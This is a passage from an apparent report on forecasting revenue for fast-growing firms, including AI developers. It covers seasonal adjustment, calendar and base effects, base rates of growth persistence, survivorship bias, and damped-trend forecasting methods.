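An analyst who sees only the firm's first four quarters cannot recover the 40% growth rate, because for any assumed growth rate, some set of seasonal factors reproduces those quarters exactly. The figures fit a firm with no growth and a very strong seasonal pattern, whose revenue next year would again be $45.9 million. They also roughly fit a firm with no seasonality whose revenue grows by 81% a year, the annualized rate between the first and fourth quarters, and would reach $86.8 million next year, compared with the true figure of $64.2 million.

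Adding a seasonal effect to the straight-line model from the previous section shows why:

log Rₜ = a + bt + s_q + eₜ

where s_q is the effect of quarter q and the four effects sum to zero. The model has five unknowns: the level a, the growth rate b and three seasonal effects, since the fourth follows from the others. In general, as R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series* notes, a seasonal pattern uses up one fewer parameter than there are periods in the year. Monthly data therefore need eleven seasonal effects, for a total of thirteen unknowns.

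A model with a starting level, a constant growth rate and three seasonal effects has five unknowns, so it needs at least five quarters of revenue. The fifth quarter allows the first comparison between the same season in different years. With only five quarters, however, the model fits any figures perfectly, leaving no data to estimate the random scatter. Until the record covers two full years, at least one season has appeared only once. If revenue in that season was unusually high by chance, the model treats the whole excess as seasonal. Separating growth from seasonality also requires assuming that growth was constant, but whether it was constant is what the forecaster wants to find out.

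Two full years of data still give a poor estimate of the fourth-quarter effect. The next table gives the uncertainty in that estimate, in natural logarithms, assuming that growth and the seasonal pattern never change and that revenue scatters randomly by 10% around them. The true effect for the invented firm is 0.14.

| Years of quarterly data | Standard error | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|
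| 2 | 0.067 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.07 |

After two years, the interval still includes a fourth-quarter effect of zero, and after three years it barely excludes zero. The effect is harder to estimate for real firms because their growth rates change.

### Minimum lengths for seasonal adjustment

Many statistical offices adjust their data with X-13ARIMA-SEATS, a program from the U.S. Census Bureau. Its older method, X-11, treats each figure as a product:

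revenue = trend × seasonal factor × irregular component.

The multiplicative form suits most economic data because seasonal swings tend to grow with the level of the series. But the trend and the seasonal factors are each hard to estimate without knowing the other, so X-11 works in rounds. It removes a crude estimate of the trend, calculates crude seasonal factors from what remains, and uses those factors to get a better estimate of the trend. It then repeats the process with the better estimate, reducing the influence of extreme values along the way.

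SAS's *The X13 Procedure*, the documentation for a commercial version of the method, gives a minimum of three years of data (12 quarters or 36 months), which may be higher if the user also fits a forecasting model. SAS's *X11 Procedure* (2025) gives a minimum of five years for a variant that always fits such a model. Even a record that meets the minimum provides few values for estimating each seasonal factor. In an example in *Getting Started with X-13ARIMA-SEATS Input Files (Accessible Output)* (Monsell, Lytras and Findley, 2016), each factor draws on seven years of surrounding values. For records of five years or less, the U.S. Census Bureau's *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Reference Manual* (2017) describes a simpler default, in which the program averages all the detrended values for each quarter into a single factor, so three years of data give an average of three numbers.

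Eurostat's *ESS guidelines on seasonal adjustment* state that the standard methods cannot adjust a series shorter than three years. For such a series, Eurostat prefers to reconstruct reliable earlier data. If that is not possible, it accepts leaving the series unadjusted and advises against non-standard methods. A firm less than three years old has no earlier data to reconstruct, so by these guidelines its figures should usually stay unadjusted. For a series of three to seven years, the standard methods work but can be unstable, so Eurostat recommends rechecking the settings more often, for example twice a year, and warning users.

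Forecasting models can technically run on less data. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, discuss the minimum for three common kinds of model: regressions like the one above, exponential smoothing (which updates its estimates with each new figure) and ARIMA models (which predict from past values and past errors). The summary in Foresight (2007), the journal that published the article, says that below this minimum the seasonal estimates have infinite margins for error. Reaching the minimum only makes the margins finite. Hyndman and Kostenko stress that the additional data needed depends on how noisy the series is, and that there are no simple rules. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* likewise finds no justification for the popular rule that 30 observations are enough.

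The U.S. Census Bureau warns that unusual events at the same time in successive years can interfere with seasonal estimates. A software firm that happens to launch a major product in two successive Novembers will seem to have a strong fourth-quarter season, and the pattern will vanish if the third launch is in May. The latest seasonal factors are also the least reliable, because there are no later years to help estimate them. The Bureau gives the example of January 2015, whose factor depends heavily on the Januaries on either side of it, so statisticians had to revise it once they had data for January 2016. Forecasters have this problem with the latest quarter, which is the one they care about most.

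### Calendar effects

Months and quarters differ in length, which distorts growth rates for firms that bill by usage. If customers use $1 million of computing a day, revenue rises 10.7%, from $28 million in a 28-day February to $31 million in March. That increase annualises to 239%, even though daily usage hasn't changed. The fall to $30 million in April annualises to −33%.

This effect is easy to remove because the calendar is known in advance. The U.S. Census Bureau's program divides each month's figure by the number of days in that month and multiplies by 30.4375, the average length of a month. February and March then both come to $30.4 million. Anthropic's 28-day window for usage fees also avoids the problem, since every window has the same length.

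The number of weekdays in a month is another source of distortion, because business customers use most software on weekdays. This number varies proportionally more than the length of the month. February 2027 has 20 weekdays and March 2027 has 23, which is 15% more. Public holidays reduce the count further, and some of them move. Easter fell on 31 March in 2024 and 20 April in 2025, so the holiday lull was partly in the first quarter in 2024 and entirely in the second quarter in 2025.

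Statisticians usually estimate weekday and holiday effects by regression, which takes years of data. A young firm that keeps daily records can often do better by comparing ordinary weeks directly, but outsiders rarely see daily figures.

Calendar effects are smaller in quarterly data. The fourth quarter has 92 days and the first has 90, so if daily usage is constant, usage revenue falls 2.2% between them, or 8.4% annualised. Year-on-year comparisons don't remove every calendar effect, because the first quarter has 91 days in a leap year. The extra day raises year-on-year growth in usage revenue by about a percentage point that year and lowers it by about the same amount the next.

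### Base effects

A growth rate depends on two figures, and the older one can change it as much as the newer one. A base effect is a change in a growth rate caused by an unusual figure in the comparison period. Suppose a firm's revenue has been $10 million a quarter for years. In quarter 5 it doubles to $20 million, perhaps because the firm wins a very large customer, and then it stays flat. The last column of the table compares revenue over the latest four quarters, often called trailing twelve months, with revenue over the previous four.

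| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Sequential growth | Year-on-year growth | Growth in trailing twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 6 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 11 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 12 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a firm's quarterly revenue doubles in quarter 5 and is otherwise flat, year-on-year growth is 100% for four quarters, then drops to zero in quarter 9, although nothing changes at the firm that quarter. Growth in trailing-twelve-month revenue is even more misleading. It keeps rising for three quarters after the firm has stopped growing and doesn't return to zero until quarter 12.

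A temporary increase produces a base effect in the other direction. If a one-off sale raises quarterly revenue from its usual $10 million to $15 million in quarter 5, and revenue then returns to $10 million, year-on-year growth is 50% in quarter 5 and −33% in quarter 9. Many online businesses had comparisons like this after the pandemic.

Forecasters can predict base effects, because they already know the comparison figures. In logarithms, year-on-year growth is the sum of the last four sequential growth rates. Moving forward one quarter adds the newest rate and drops the one from a year earlier, so

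change in year-on-year growth = latest sequential growth − sequential growth in the same quarter last year.

The firm in the first section, for example, grew by 20% in its sixth quarter, compared with 25% in its second, so its year-on-year growth fell from 175% to 164% (2.75 × 1.20/1.25 = 2.64). If the firm had grown by 37.5% in quarter 5 and an analyst expected 20% in quarter 9, year-on-year growth would fall sharply on that forecast, even with no further deterioration in the business.

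### Seasonal patterns in technology revenue

Sellers of business software tend to sign the most contracts at the end of the year, when customers spend what is left in their budgets and sales staff try to meet annual targets. Salesforce, whose financial year ends in January, has long said in its annual reports that the fourth quarter is its strongest for new business and renewals. The peak can also follow the seller's own financial year. Oracle's ends in May, and its revenue has historically been highest in the March-to-May quarter.

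Subscription accounting spreads each contract's value over its term, which smooths out much of the seasonal pattern in revenue. The seasonal peak appears mainly in bookings and customer invoices, so a run rate based on newly signed contracts is much more seasonal than recognised revenue from the same customers.

Usage revenue, by contrast, tends to weaken at the end of the year because offices are closed. Snowflake, which charges customers for the computing they use to analyse data, has reported weaker usage around the year-end holidays. Ehsan's list of cautions from Anthropic's filing includes the same effect on the company's run rate. An AI developer with both kinds of revenue could therefore report record contract signings and falling usage in the same month.

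Advertising peaks before Christmas, and Facebook's early accounts show how hard this seasonal peak is to measure in a young firm. The registration statement for its 2012 share offering gives revenue for eight quarters: $345 million, $431 million, $467 million and $731 million in 2010, then $731 million, $895 million, $954 million and $1,131 million in 2011. Revenue grew 57% in the fourth quarter of 2010, or 500% when annualised, and did not grow in the next quarter. Annual revenue rose 88% in 2011.

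The model with a trend and four seasonal effects, fitted to these eight figures, estimates Facebook's fourth quarter at 8% above trend, with a 95% interval from 14% below to 35% above. Revenue rose 57% from the third quarter to the fourth in the first year and 19% in the second, and two observations this far apart give little information about the usual size of the seasonal effect. In the first quarter of 2012, just before the offering, revenue fell by 6% but was still 45% higher than a year earlier. An investor who knew about seasonality would have expected a weak quarter but could not have estimated from Facebook's own record how weak it would be.

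Rapid growth also hides seasonality. If a firm's trend rises by 25% a quarter, a seasonal drop of 17% still leaves revenue slightly higher than in the quarter before. When growth slows, the same drop becomes obvious and may look like a collapse. Amazon, a more mature company, had sales of $187.8 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 and $155.7 billion in the next, a fall of 17%, while year-on-year growth was about 9%.

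Firms can also change their own seasonal patterns. Amazon held its Prime Day sale in June in 2021 and in July in 2022, which shifted those sales from the second quarter to the third. Its year-on-year revenue growth was 7% in the second quarter of 2022 and 15% in the third, and part of that increase came from the later sale date.

ChatGPT had existed for only about six months when its web traffic first fell. Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites, reported a drop of nearly 10% from May to June 2023, a similar one in July and a smaller one in August. Possible explanations were that students had stopped using it for homework over the summer, that the novelty had worn off, or that users had moved to the new mobile app, which web figures don't include. With no earlier summer for comparison, it was impossible to tell from the traffic record whether the drop was seasonal. Revenue may behave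 differently from traffic, since a subscriber on holiday may keep paying, but it is similarly hard to tell whether a summer slowdown in revenue is seasonal, as with Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to handle seasonality is to compare the same quarter in successive years. A stable seasonal pattern then cancels out, which is why the invented seasonal firm's year-on-year growth is always 40%. Eurostat recommends calculating sequential growth only from seasonally adjusted data, and year-on-year growth from data adjusted only for calendar effects.

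Calculating year-on-year growth uses up a whole year of data, so a six-quarter record yields only two rates. Each rate describes growth about a quarter and a half earlier, and any base effect stays in the year-on-year figures for a full year.

A trailing twelve-month total includes each season once. The total needs only four quarters of data, but comparing it with the previous year's total needs eight, and the resulting growth rate is centred about three quarters back. Measuring the trailing total's growth from one quarter to the next gives an earlier signal. For the invented seasonal firm, this growth is 8.3%, 8.3%, 8.4% and 10.2% over the second year, which is much steadier than growth in quarterly revenue but still slightly seasonal. Because the total covers a full year, it also understates the current size of a fast-growing firm.

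For monthly data, R-bloggers suggests describing seasonality with Fourier terms, which are sine and cosine waves. One pair describes a smooth yearly cycle with two parameters instead of eleven. It would suit a gradual summer lull but would badly blur a sharp December peak.

A forecaster can also borrow the seasonal pattern from elsewhere. Leonard (2007), in *Forecasting Short Seasonal Time Series Using Aggregate and Analogous Series*, recommends supplementing a product's short history with data from similar products and from the larger total to which the product belongs. For a young advertising platform, these might be the financial accounts of older platforms and figures for all online advertising. Of these remedies, only this one can work with less than a year of data.

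The borrowed pattern may not fit the firm. Suppose an analyst applies the factors 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.15 to a firm whose true fourth-quarter factor is only 1.05, with 0.983 in the other quarters. The firm's underlying growth is again a steady 8.8% a quarter. Its revenue rises by 16% from the third quarter to the fourth, but its adjusted revenue falls by 4%.

Chen and Boylan (2007), in *Use of individual and group seasonal indices in subaggregate demand forecasting*, compared seasonal factors estimated for each product separately with factors estimated for a group. In simulations, the rules they derived for choosing between the two gave more accurate forecasts than using any one method throughout.

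An analyst can also combine the two sources, weighting each by its reliability. If similar firms' fourth-quarter effects typically differ from the group average by about 5%, and the firm's own two-year estimate has a standard error of 6.7%, the best weight on the firm's own estimate is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.067²), or 36%. With five years of data, that weight rises to 62%. The calculation depends on how much similar firms differ, and for a new kind of business, such as selling access to AI models, there may be no established firms to estimate this from.

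## How long rapid growth has lasted in large samples of firms

When a firm's own record is too short to show a seasonal pattern, a forecaster can borrow one from similar firms, and the same approach works for growth. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. For a fast-growing firm, the useful one is the share of earlier fast growers that were still growing fast some years later.

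Very fast growth is fairly common over one year and rare over ten. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, measured the growth of American companies listed on the three main exchanges from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 firms in an average year. In a typical year, the fastest 2% increased their sales by more than 122%. Over five years the fastest 2% grew by more than 40% a year, and over ten years by more than 28% a year. Median growth was 10% to 11% a year over all three periods. These rates include inflation and are slightly higher than ordinary sales growth because they are calculated per share with dividends reinvested.

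### Gibrat's law

Economists often start from Gibrat's law, which the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. Under this law, a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. If x is the firm's size, such as its annual sales, and ε is a random growth rate, then

xₜ = xₜ₋₁(1 + εₜ).

The usual version of Gibrat's law also assumes that a firm's growth in one year is independent of its growth in earlier years. In logarithms this is a random walk with drift, so a forecaster who uses that model is assuming the law holds. Coad (2006), in *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation*, notes that under the law, multiplying many independent growth rates produces the size distribution found in real economies, with many small firms and a few enormous ones.

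Under Gibrat's law, a firm with $50 billion of sales should be as likely to double them as one with $50 million, and a firm that doubled its sales last year should be no more likely than any other to double them this year.

### Growth and size

The first consequence is clearly false. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016), a Credit Suisse report, groups the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value from 1950 to 2015 according to their sales. The table gives their growth as an annual rate after inflation, with sales in 2015 dollars. The first three columns of figures cover the following three years.

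| Starting sales | Median growth | Average growth | Standard deviation (points) | Share above 45% a year for 3 years | Share above 45% a year for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 11.7% | 21.2% | 40.0 | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| $1.25 to $2 billion | 6.2% | 8.6% | 14.0 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| $4.5 to $7 billion | 4.4% | 5.7% | 11.6 | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Over $25 billion | 2.2% | 2.4% | 10.9 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
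| Over $50 billion | 1.5% | 1.2% | 10.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both the average and the spread of growth rates fall as firms get larger. The spread falls partly because a large firm usually sells several products, and a good year for one can offset a bad year for another. The standard deviation of growth rates is 15.9 points for firms with sales between $325 million and $700 million and 10.9 points for those above $25 billion, a fall of about a third. If a $25 billion firm behaved like fifty independent $500 million firms, its standard deviation would be only about a seventh of theirs, so the parts of a large firm evidently tend to rise and fall together.

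The top row probably overstates the growth of ordinary small firms. When a company with less than $325 million of sales ranks among the world's 1,000 most valuable, it is often because investors already expect it to grow quickly.

Mauboussin and colleagues applied the figures to Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, said in February 2015 that he hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion. The fastest growth any firm of that size had sustained for ten years was 30% to 35% a year. Tesla then became one of the two fastest American companies to go from about $10 billion of revenue to $100 billion. That took seven years, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, or less than 40% a year, which was still below Musk's target.

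### Whether one fast year follows another

Chan and colleagues tested the second consequence of Gibrat's law by counting runs. A firm has a five-year run if it grows faster than the median firm in each of five consecutive years. If a firm's growth each year were independent of its growth in other years, 1 firm in 32, or 3.1%, would have such a run. In sales, 6.3% of firms had one. Over ten years the share was 0.9%, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Among technology and pharmaceutical firms, 8.5% had five-year runs, but the median they had to beat included slow-growing businesses such as utilities.

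Firms whose sales growth had beaten the median for several years were also more likely than chance to keep beating it. Among firms that had beaten it three years in a row, 22.8% did so for three more years, nearly twice the 12.5% expected by chance. Among those that had beaten it five years in a row, 63% beat it again the next year.

Sales growth does persist, but the test is easy to pass. Beating the median took growth of only about 11% in a typical year, and a firm could fall from 100% growth to 15% without ending its run. Growth in profits did not persist. Five-year runs in earnings occurred in 3.0% of firms, almost exactly the share expected by chance. Chan and colleagues point out that a firm can raise its sales by cutting prices without raising its profits.

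Coad found the opposite pattern among smaller firms. He followed 10,000 French manufacturers with at least 20 employees from 1996 to 2002, leaving out any that merged or restructured, and measured the correlation between sales growth in one year and the next. For the typical firm it was about −0.05, so a firm that grew 20 points faster than average one year would tend to grow about one point slower than average the next. The correlation was more negative for small firms and for those with extreme growth. It was −0.14 for the fastest growers in the smallest tenth of firms and 0.06 for the typical firm in the largest tenth.

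Timing may explain part of the negative correlation. If a large order arrives in December instead of January, it raises one year's growth and lowers the next year's. Any scatter around a fixed trend line has the same effect. Such temporary effects matter less over longer periods. When Coad measured growth over two or three years, the correlation was mostly positive, though tiny.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a firm's growth in one period correlates positively or negatively with its growth in the next. Two studies of large American and British firms found correlations of 0.33 and 0.30 between successive periods of four to six years. Others found negative correlations for German, Japanese and Italian firms, and some found no correlation. Coad attributes much of the disagreement to the mix of large and small firms in each sample.

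Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, studied the fastest growers among Swedish firms from 1997 to 2008, using a dataset of 432,689 observations. These firms had declining growth rates in the three years before their spurt, and very few repeated it. Daunfeldt, Halvarsson and Mihaescu (2016), in *High-Growth Firms*, found that Swedish high-growth firms tended to start with low profits and weak finances, so they may be unable to pay for a second expansion. However, the data for this study came from 2007 to 2010, when the financial crisis made borrowing unusually hard.

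Most firms in these samples were not software companies, which can serve new customers without building a factory. McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow* (2014) covers about 3,000 software and online-services companies from 1980 to 2012. Of these, 28% reached $100 million of annual revenue, 3% reached $1 billion, and only 17 companies passed $4 billion. Half the sample had grown by more than 60% a year before reaching $100 million, but only 10%, which McKinsey calls "supergrowers", were still growing that fast when they got there. About 85% of the supergrowers could not sustain their growth rate, and fewer than a quarter of those that lost it regained it.

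Supergrowers were eight times as likely to go from $100 million to $1 billion as firms growing by less than 20% a year, and three times as likely as firms in between. About 11% of all firms that reached $100 million went on to $1 billion, so these ratios imply that between 27% and 50% of supergrowers did, depending on how the other firms were divided between the two slower groups. At 60% growth a year, every supergrower would have reached $1 billion within five years. The true share may be somewhat higher, since firms that reached $100 million shortly before 2012 had little time to grow further.

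### Regression to the mean and selection

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. It happens whenever part of a result is temporary, because that part is unlikely to be as favourable again.

Suppose 1,000 firms have underlying growth rates that average 40% a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Luck, such as a competitor's outage or one very large order, adds yearly variation with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The ten fastest growers in a given year will average about 106%. Differences in underlying growth account for 36% of the total variance (15² out of 15² + 20²), so they explain only about 24 points of the ten firms' 66-point lead over the average. The next year those firms will average about 64%, even though their underlying growth rates have not changed.

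An observer who picks firms at random would rarely notice this drop, because lucky and unlucky firms cancel out. But journalists and investors usually notice a firm because it has just grown exceptionally fast, so its recent growth is a biased estimate of its underlying growth. A longer observation window reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a firm can also be lucky for eighteen months.

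Competition slows growth, but Mauboussin and colleagues show that it can't be the only cause of the slowdown. They ranked about 6,600 companies by their cash return on investment in 2005, and by 2015 the best fifth had moved towards the average. They then ranked the companies by their returns in 2015 and traced them backwards. The best fifth in 2015 had also been closer to the average in 2005, which competition can't explain because it can't work backwards in time. The overall spread of returns hardly changed over the decade, because other firms had taken the places of those that moved towards the middle.

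For the same reason, firms chosen because they grew rapidly in one period will usually have grown more slowly before and after it, as the Swedish firms did.

### Survivorship bias

Selection leads a forecaster to overrate a particular firm. Survivorship bias also leads the forecaster to overrate the firms used for comparison, because researchers can calculate five-year growth only for firms that survived five years.

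Counting only the firms that survive can greatly overstate a group's growth. Suppose 100 start-ups each have $10 million of revenue, and three years later half have failed and the other half have doubled their revenue. The survivors grew by 100%, but the group's total revenue, which would matter to a lender to all 100 firms, has not changed.

Chan and colleagues' sample had 2,900 firms in the average year, of which only 1,265 survived for ten years. To estimate the survivorship bias, they compared the ten-year survivors with firms that lasted at least five years but not ten. Median sales growth was 10.9% a year for the survivors and 8.4% for the others. Among the survivors, 6.6% had five-year runs of above-median sales growth, compared with 4.5% of the others. The comparison leaves out firms that disappeared within five years, so the full bias is probably larger.

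Firms can drop out of a sample without failing. Mauboussin and colleagues report that about half of all public companies cease to exist within ten years of listing, mostly because of mergers and acquisitions. A larger company may buy a young firm at the height of its growth, which removes a success from the sample. Survivorship can also exaggerate recoveries. Chan and colleagues warn that after several bad years, the firms that remain are likely to be the ones that improved.

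### Combining a firm's growth with the base rate

A forecaster need not choose between a firm's own record and the base rate. Mauboussin and colleagues give a formula for combining them:

estimate = group average + w × (firm's growth − group average).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The forecaster relies entirely on the firm's record when w is 1 and entirely on the group when w is 0.

Take the firm with $10 million of quarterly revenue in the section on projecting a few quarters forward. It had grown by 25% a quarter, or 144% a year, over six quarters, and the random-walk model assumed shocks of about 10% a quarter. Its yearly growth rate then has a standard error of about 44 points. Firms in the smallest size group of *The Base Rate Book* grew by an average of 21% a year over three years, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Weighting each by its reliability, as with seasonal factors,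 gives

w = 40²/(40² + 44²) = 45%,

and the estimate is 21% + 0.45 × (144% − 21%) = 76% a year. With twelve quarters of data the standard error would fall to 29 points, the weight would rise to about 65% and the estimate to 101%.

This weight is probably too high. The 40-point spread includes luck as well as lasting differences between firms, and the calculation allows for error in measuring past growth but not for change in the firm's underlying growth rate over the next three years. Mauboussin and colleagues suggest using the correlation between past and future results as the weight, which accounts for both luck and real change. The two studies of large firms in Coad's survey suggest a weight of about 0.3 for periods of several years, and studies that found weaker correlations would suggest a lower one. A weight of 0.3 gives an estimate of 58% a year.

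| Method | Weight on the firm's record | Annual growth | Quarterly revenue after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's record only | 100% | 144% | $146 million |
| Weight from measurement error | 45% | 76% | $55 million |
| Weight from historical correlation | 30% | 58% | $39 million |
| Group average only | 0% | 21% | $18 million |

The choice of weight changes the forecast far more than refining the estimate of the firm's past growth does. The correlation should cover the same length of time as the forecast. Raising a one-year correlation to a power overstates how quickly results regress toward the mean, as Mauboussin and colleagues show with the cash returns of makers of consumer staples. The one-year correlation of 0.89 implies 0.63 after four years, but the actual four-year correlation was 0.78.

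The group's growth rates exclude inflation, so a growth forecast for a real firm in ordinary dollars should be a few percentage points higher. The group also includes only firms valuable enough to rank among the world's top 1,000, so its average is probably too high for a typical small firm.

### Choosing the comparison class

The group average depends on which firms the forecaster puts in the group, and people tend to choose the ones they remember. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) compares Anthropic with Google, Zoom and Snowflake, all famous for growing quickly. Google's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, or about 147% a year. Famous cases show what is possible but not how likely it is, because they leave out the firms that grew as fast for a while and then stalled.

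Mauboussin and colleagues describe research by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, who recommend starting from a large, unbiased group of cases and giving more weight to those most like the one at hand. In one of their experiments, private equity investors forecast an average return of almost 30% on a current deal. They then wrote down the returns on two similar past deals, which averaged close to 20%. When allowed to revise their forecasts, more than 80% of those who had forecast a higher return than on the past deals lowered it.

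Requiring a comparison group to resemble the firm more closely leaves fewer companies in it. In October 2025 Epoch AI looked for precedents for OpenAI, which expected its revenue to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. It found four American companies in fifty years that had grown from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in three years: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Of these, only Google has since reached $100 billion. Seven American companies had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in less than a decade, at a median rate of about 30% a year, but none had done it in three years.

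Even that 30% median overstates what a typical company with $10 billion of revenue can expect, because the seven companies were included for having reached $100 billion. The list may also be incomplete, since Epoch AI relied largely on AI models to find the cases and checked only some by hand. Epoch AI also concedes that the thresholds are arbitrary. Nvidia, for instance, is listed as taking eight years but made most of the climb in two of them.

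### Firms without precedent

Some firms seem to have no fair comparison group. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. But OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's grew even faster. Forecasts based on the usual growth of companies their size would have been far too low for both.

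A less extreme case shows that base rates can go out of date. Mauboussin and Callahan (2021), in *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, recall a 2017 *Economist* article about a forecast that Amazon's sales would grow by 16% a year until 2025, from $136 billion in 2016. The article cited their earlier finding that no company with over $100 billion of sales had ever grown so fast for so long. Amazon's sales then grew by 25% a year to $514 billion in 2022, almost the level forecast for 2025.

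Mauboussin and Callahan attribute such changes to the growing importance of software and other intangible assets. These assets cost little to copy, so successful firms can expand faster than a manufacturer could, but a better product can quickly make the assets obsolete. Growth rates should therefore be higher on average and more spread out. Among large listed American companies from 1984 to 2020, median growth over five years was 7.9% a year for technology firms and 5.0% for manufacturers, with standard deviations of 16.5 and 13.1 points. These differences support the idea but are far too small to make annual growth of 100% normal for a large technology firm.

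An outcome can be possible even if a table of base rates shows it at zero. *The Base Rate Book* has 41,645 ten-year observations, or about 4,000 for each of its ten size groups. Periods that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, so each group holds perhaps 400 independent cases. If no firm in those 400 cases grew by more than 45% a year, the true chance could still be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, a few exceptions among several hundred large companies would be unsurprising.

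Broad size groups are a poor guide to a firm that is already far outside the usual range, but the narrow groups are too small to replace them. Besides OpenAI, Epoch AI found only three companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a single year from above $10 billion. Nvidia did it twice, Gilead Sciences did it with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy did it during a spike in gas prices. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and then fell over the next two years. Counting Nvidia as the one firm in three that kept growing gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true proportion.

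Firms with exceptional records are still subject to regression to the mean. The firm with the fastest growth on record at a given size has usually had both a very good business and unusually good luck. The forecaster must estimate how much each contributed. The firm's revenue figures help little with this, but evidence about what caused the growth may help more. Gilead's growth came from a single drug and Cheniere's from a single price spike, whereas Google kept finding new uses for a growing advertising business.

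You and Bye apply this kind of reasoning to AI developers. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold after it released ChatGPT, then slowed to tripling in 2024. The growth that followed the release of better coding agents in late 2025 may also slow as customers finish adopting them. That growth will continue if further improvements in AI each start a new wave of adoption, but You and Bye do not know how many such improvements lie ahead.

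The size of the world economy also limits how long rapid growth can last, regardless of how other firms have grown. Anthropic and OpenAI together had a revenue run rate of about $100 billion. If that tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so growth at that pace must end before then.

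## Tests of forecasting methods on past data

Base rates describe how other firms grew, but a forecaster also needs a rule for forecasting next year's revenue from one firm's record. Researchers compare such rules by back-testing, which means forecasting the later part of a series from the earlier part alone and measuring the error.

The two invented firms in the section on projecting a few quarters forward both grew from $4.0 million to $13.2 million in six quarters, one steadily and the other at a falling rate. A forecaster who hides the last two quarters and extends the average growth of the first four would predict $12.7 million in quarter 6 for the steady firm and $26.7 million for the slowing one. Shrinking the growth rate by a fifth each quarter lowers the forecasts to $11.3 million and $22.2 million, which is closer to the actual figure for the slowing firm but further from it for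 the steady one.

A six-quarter record is too short to test a two-year forecast and allows very little testing of shorter ones. Researchers therefore test methods on large collections of longer series, often from many starting dates, as Farmer and Lafond did with technology costs.

A back-test is fair only if the forecaster uses nothing learned after the date on which the forecast starts. Someone who tries twenty methods on the later data and reports only the best one has broken this rule, and the result is misleading because some method will do well by luck. To prevent this, the organisers of forecasting competitions withhold the later figures until every entry is in.

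### Measuring the error

The two most common error measures in these competitions are sMAPE and MASE, and *fETSmcs* (2022) gives formulas for both. If y is the actual figure and f the forecast, then

sMAPE = average of 2|y − f|/(|y| + |f|).

If revenue turns out to be $10 million, forecasts of $20 million and $5 million both have a symmetric percentage error of 67%. The ordinary percentage error would be 100% for the high forecast and 50% for the low one, so it favours methods that forecast too little.

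MASE is the average forecast error divided by the average year-over-year change in the known part of the series. For quarterly data, this is the change from each quarter to the same quarter a year later. A MASE of 2 means that the average error was twice the average change.

### Linear and damped trends

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' current level and revises it with each new figure. The version with a trend, published by Charles Holt in 1957, also keeps a running estimate of the change per period and extends it in a straight line. Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie added a damping parameter φ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the trend. If Lₜ is the level and Tₜ the trend, then

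Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + φTₜ₋₁)

Tₜ = β(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φTₜ₋₁

and the forecast for h periods ahead is

Lₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)Tₜ.

The weights α and β, also between 0 and 1, control how strongly the newest figure changes the estimates. Suppose the level was $9 million, the trend was $1 million a quarter, φ is 0.8, and α and β are both 0.5. The forecast for the next quarter is $9.8 million. If actual revenue is $11 million, the new level is halfway between the forecast and the actual figure, at $10.4 million. The level has risen by $1.4 million, and averaging that with the damped old trend of $0.8 million gives a new trend of $1.1 million. The forecasts for the following two quarters are $11.3 million and $12.0 million.

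When the damping parameter φ is 1, the damped trend method is the same as Holt's linear trend. Without a trend, it becomes simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts the same level for every future period. *Why the damped trend works* shows that fitting the method in effect selects among such special cases, which range from a random walk to a fixed trend.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested exponential smoothing with a damped trend on the 1,001 series from the first large forecasting competition. It was more accurate than smoothing with a linear trend, especially for forecasts far ahead.

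Gardner had worked on inventory forecasts for the US Navy, where overestimating demand for spare parts led to excess stocks. Gardner (2015) recalls in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that the damped trend cut a real inventory system's investment in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with simple smoothing. The linear trend consistently overestimated demand.

### A damped path for a fast-growing firm

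The original method damps the dollar change in revenue. For a firm whose revenue compounds, a forecaster can damp the percentage growth rate instead. The table starts from a firm whose quarterly revenue has just grown by 20% to $10 million, and multiplies its growth rate by 0.8 each quarter. The last column adds the latest quarter's increase, $1.67 million, every quarter, as Holt's linear trend would.

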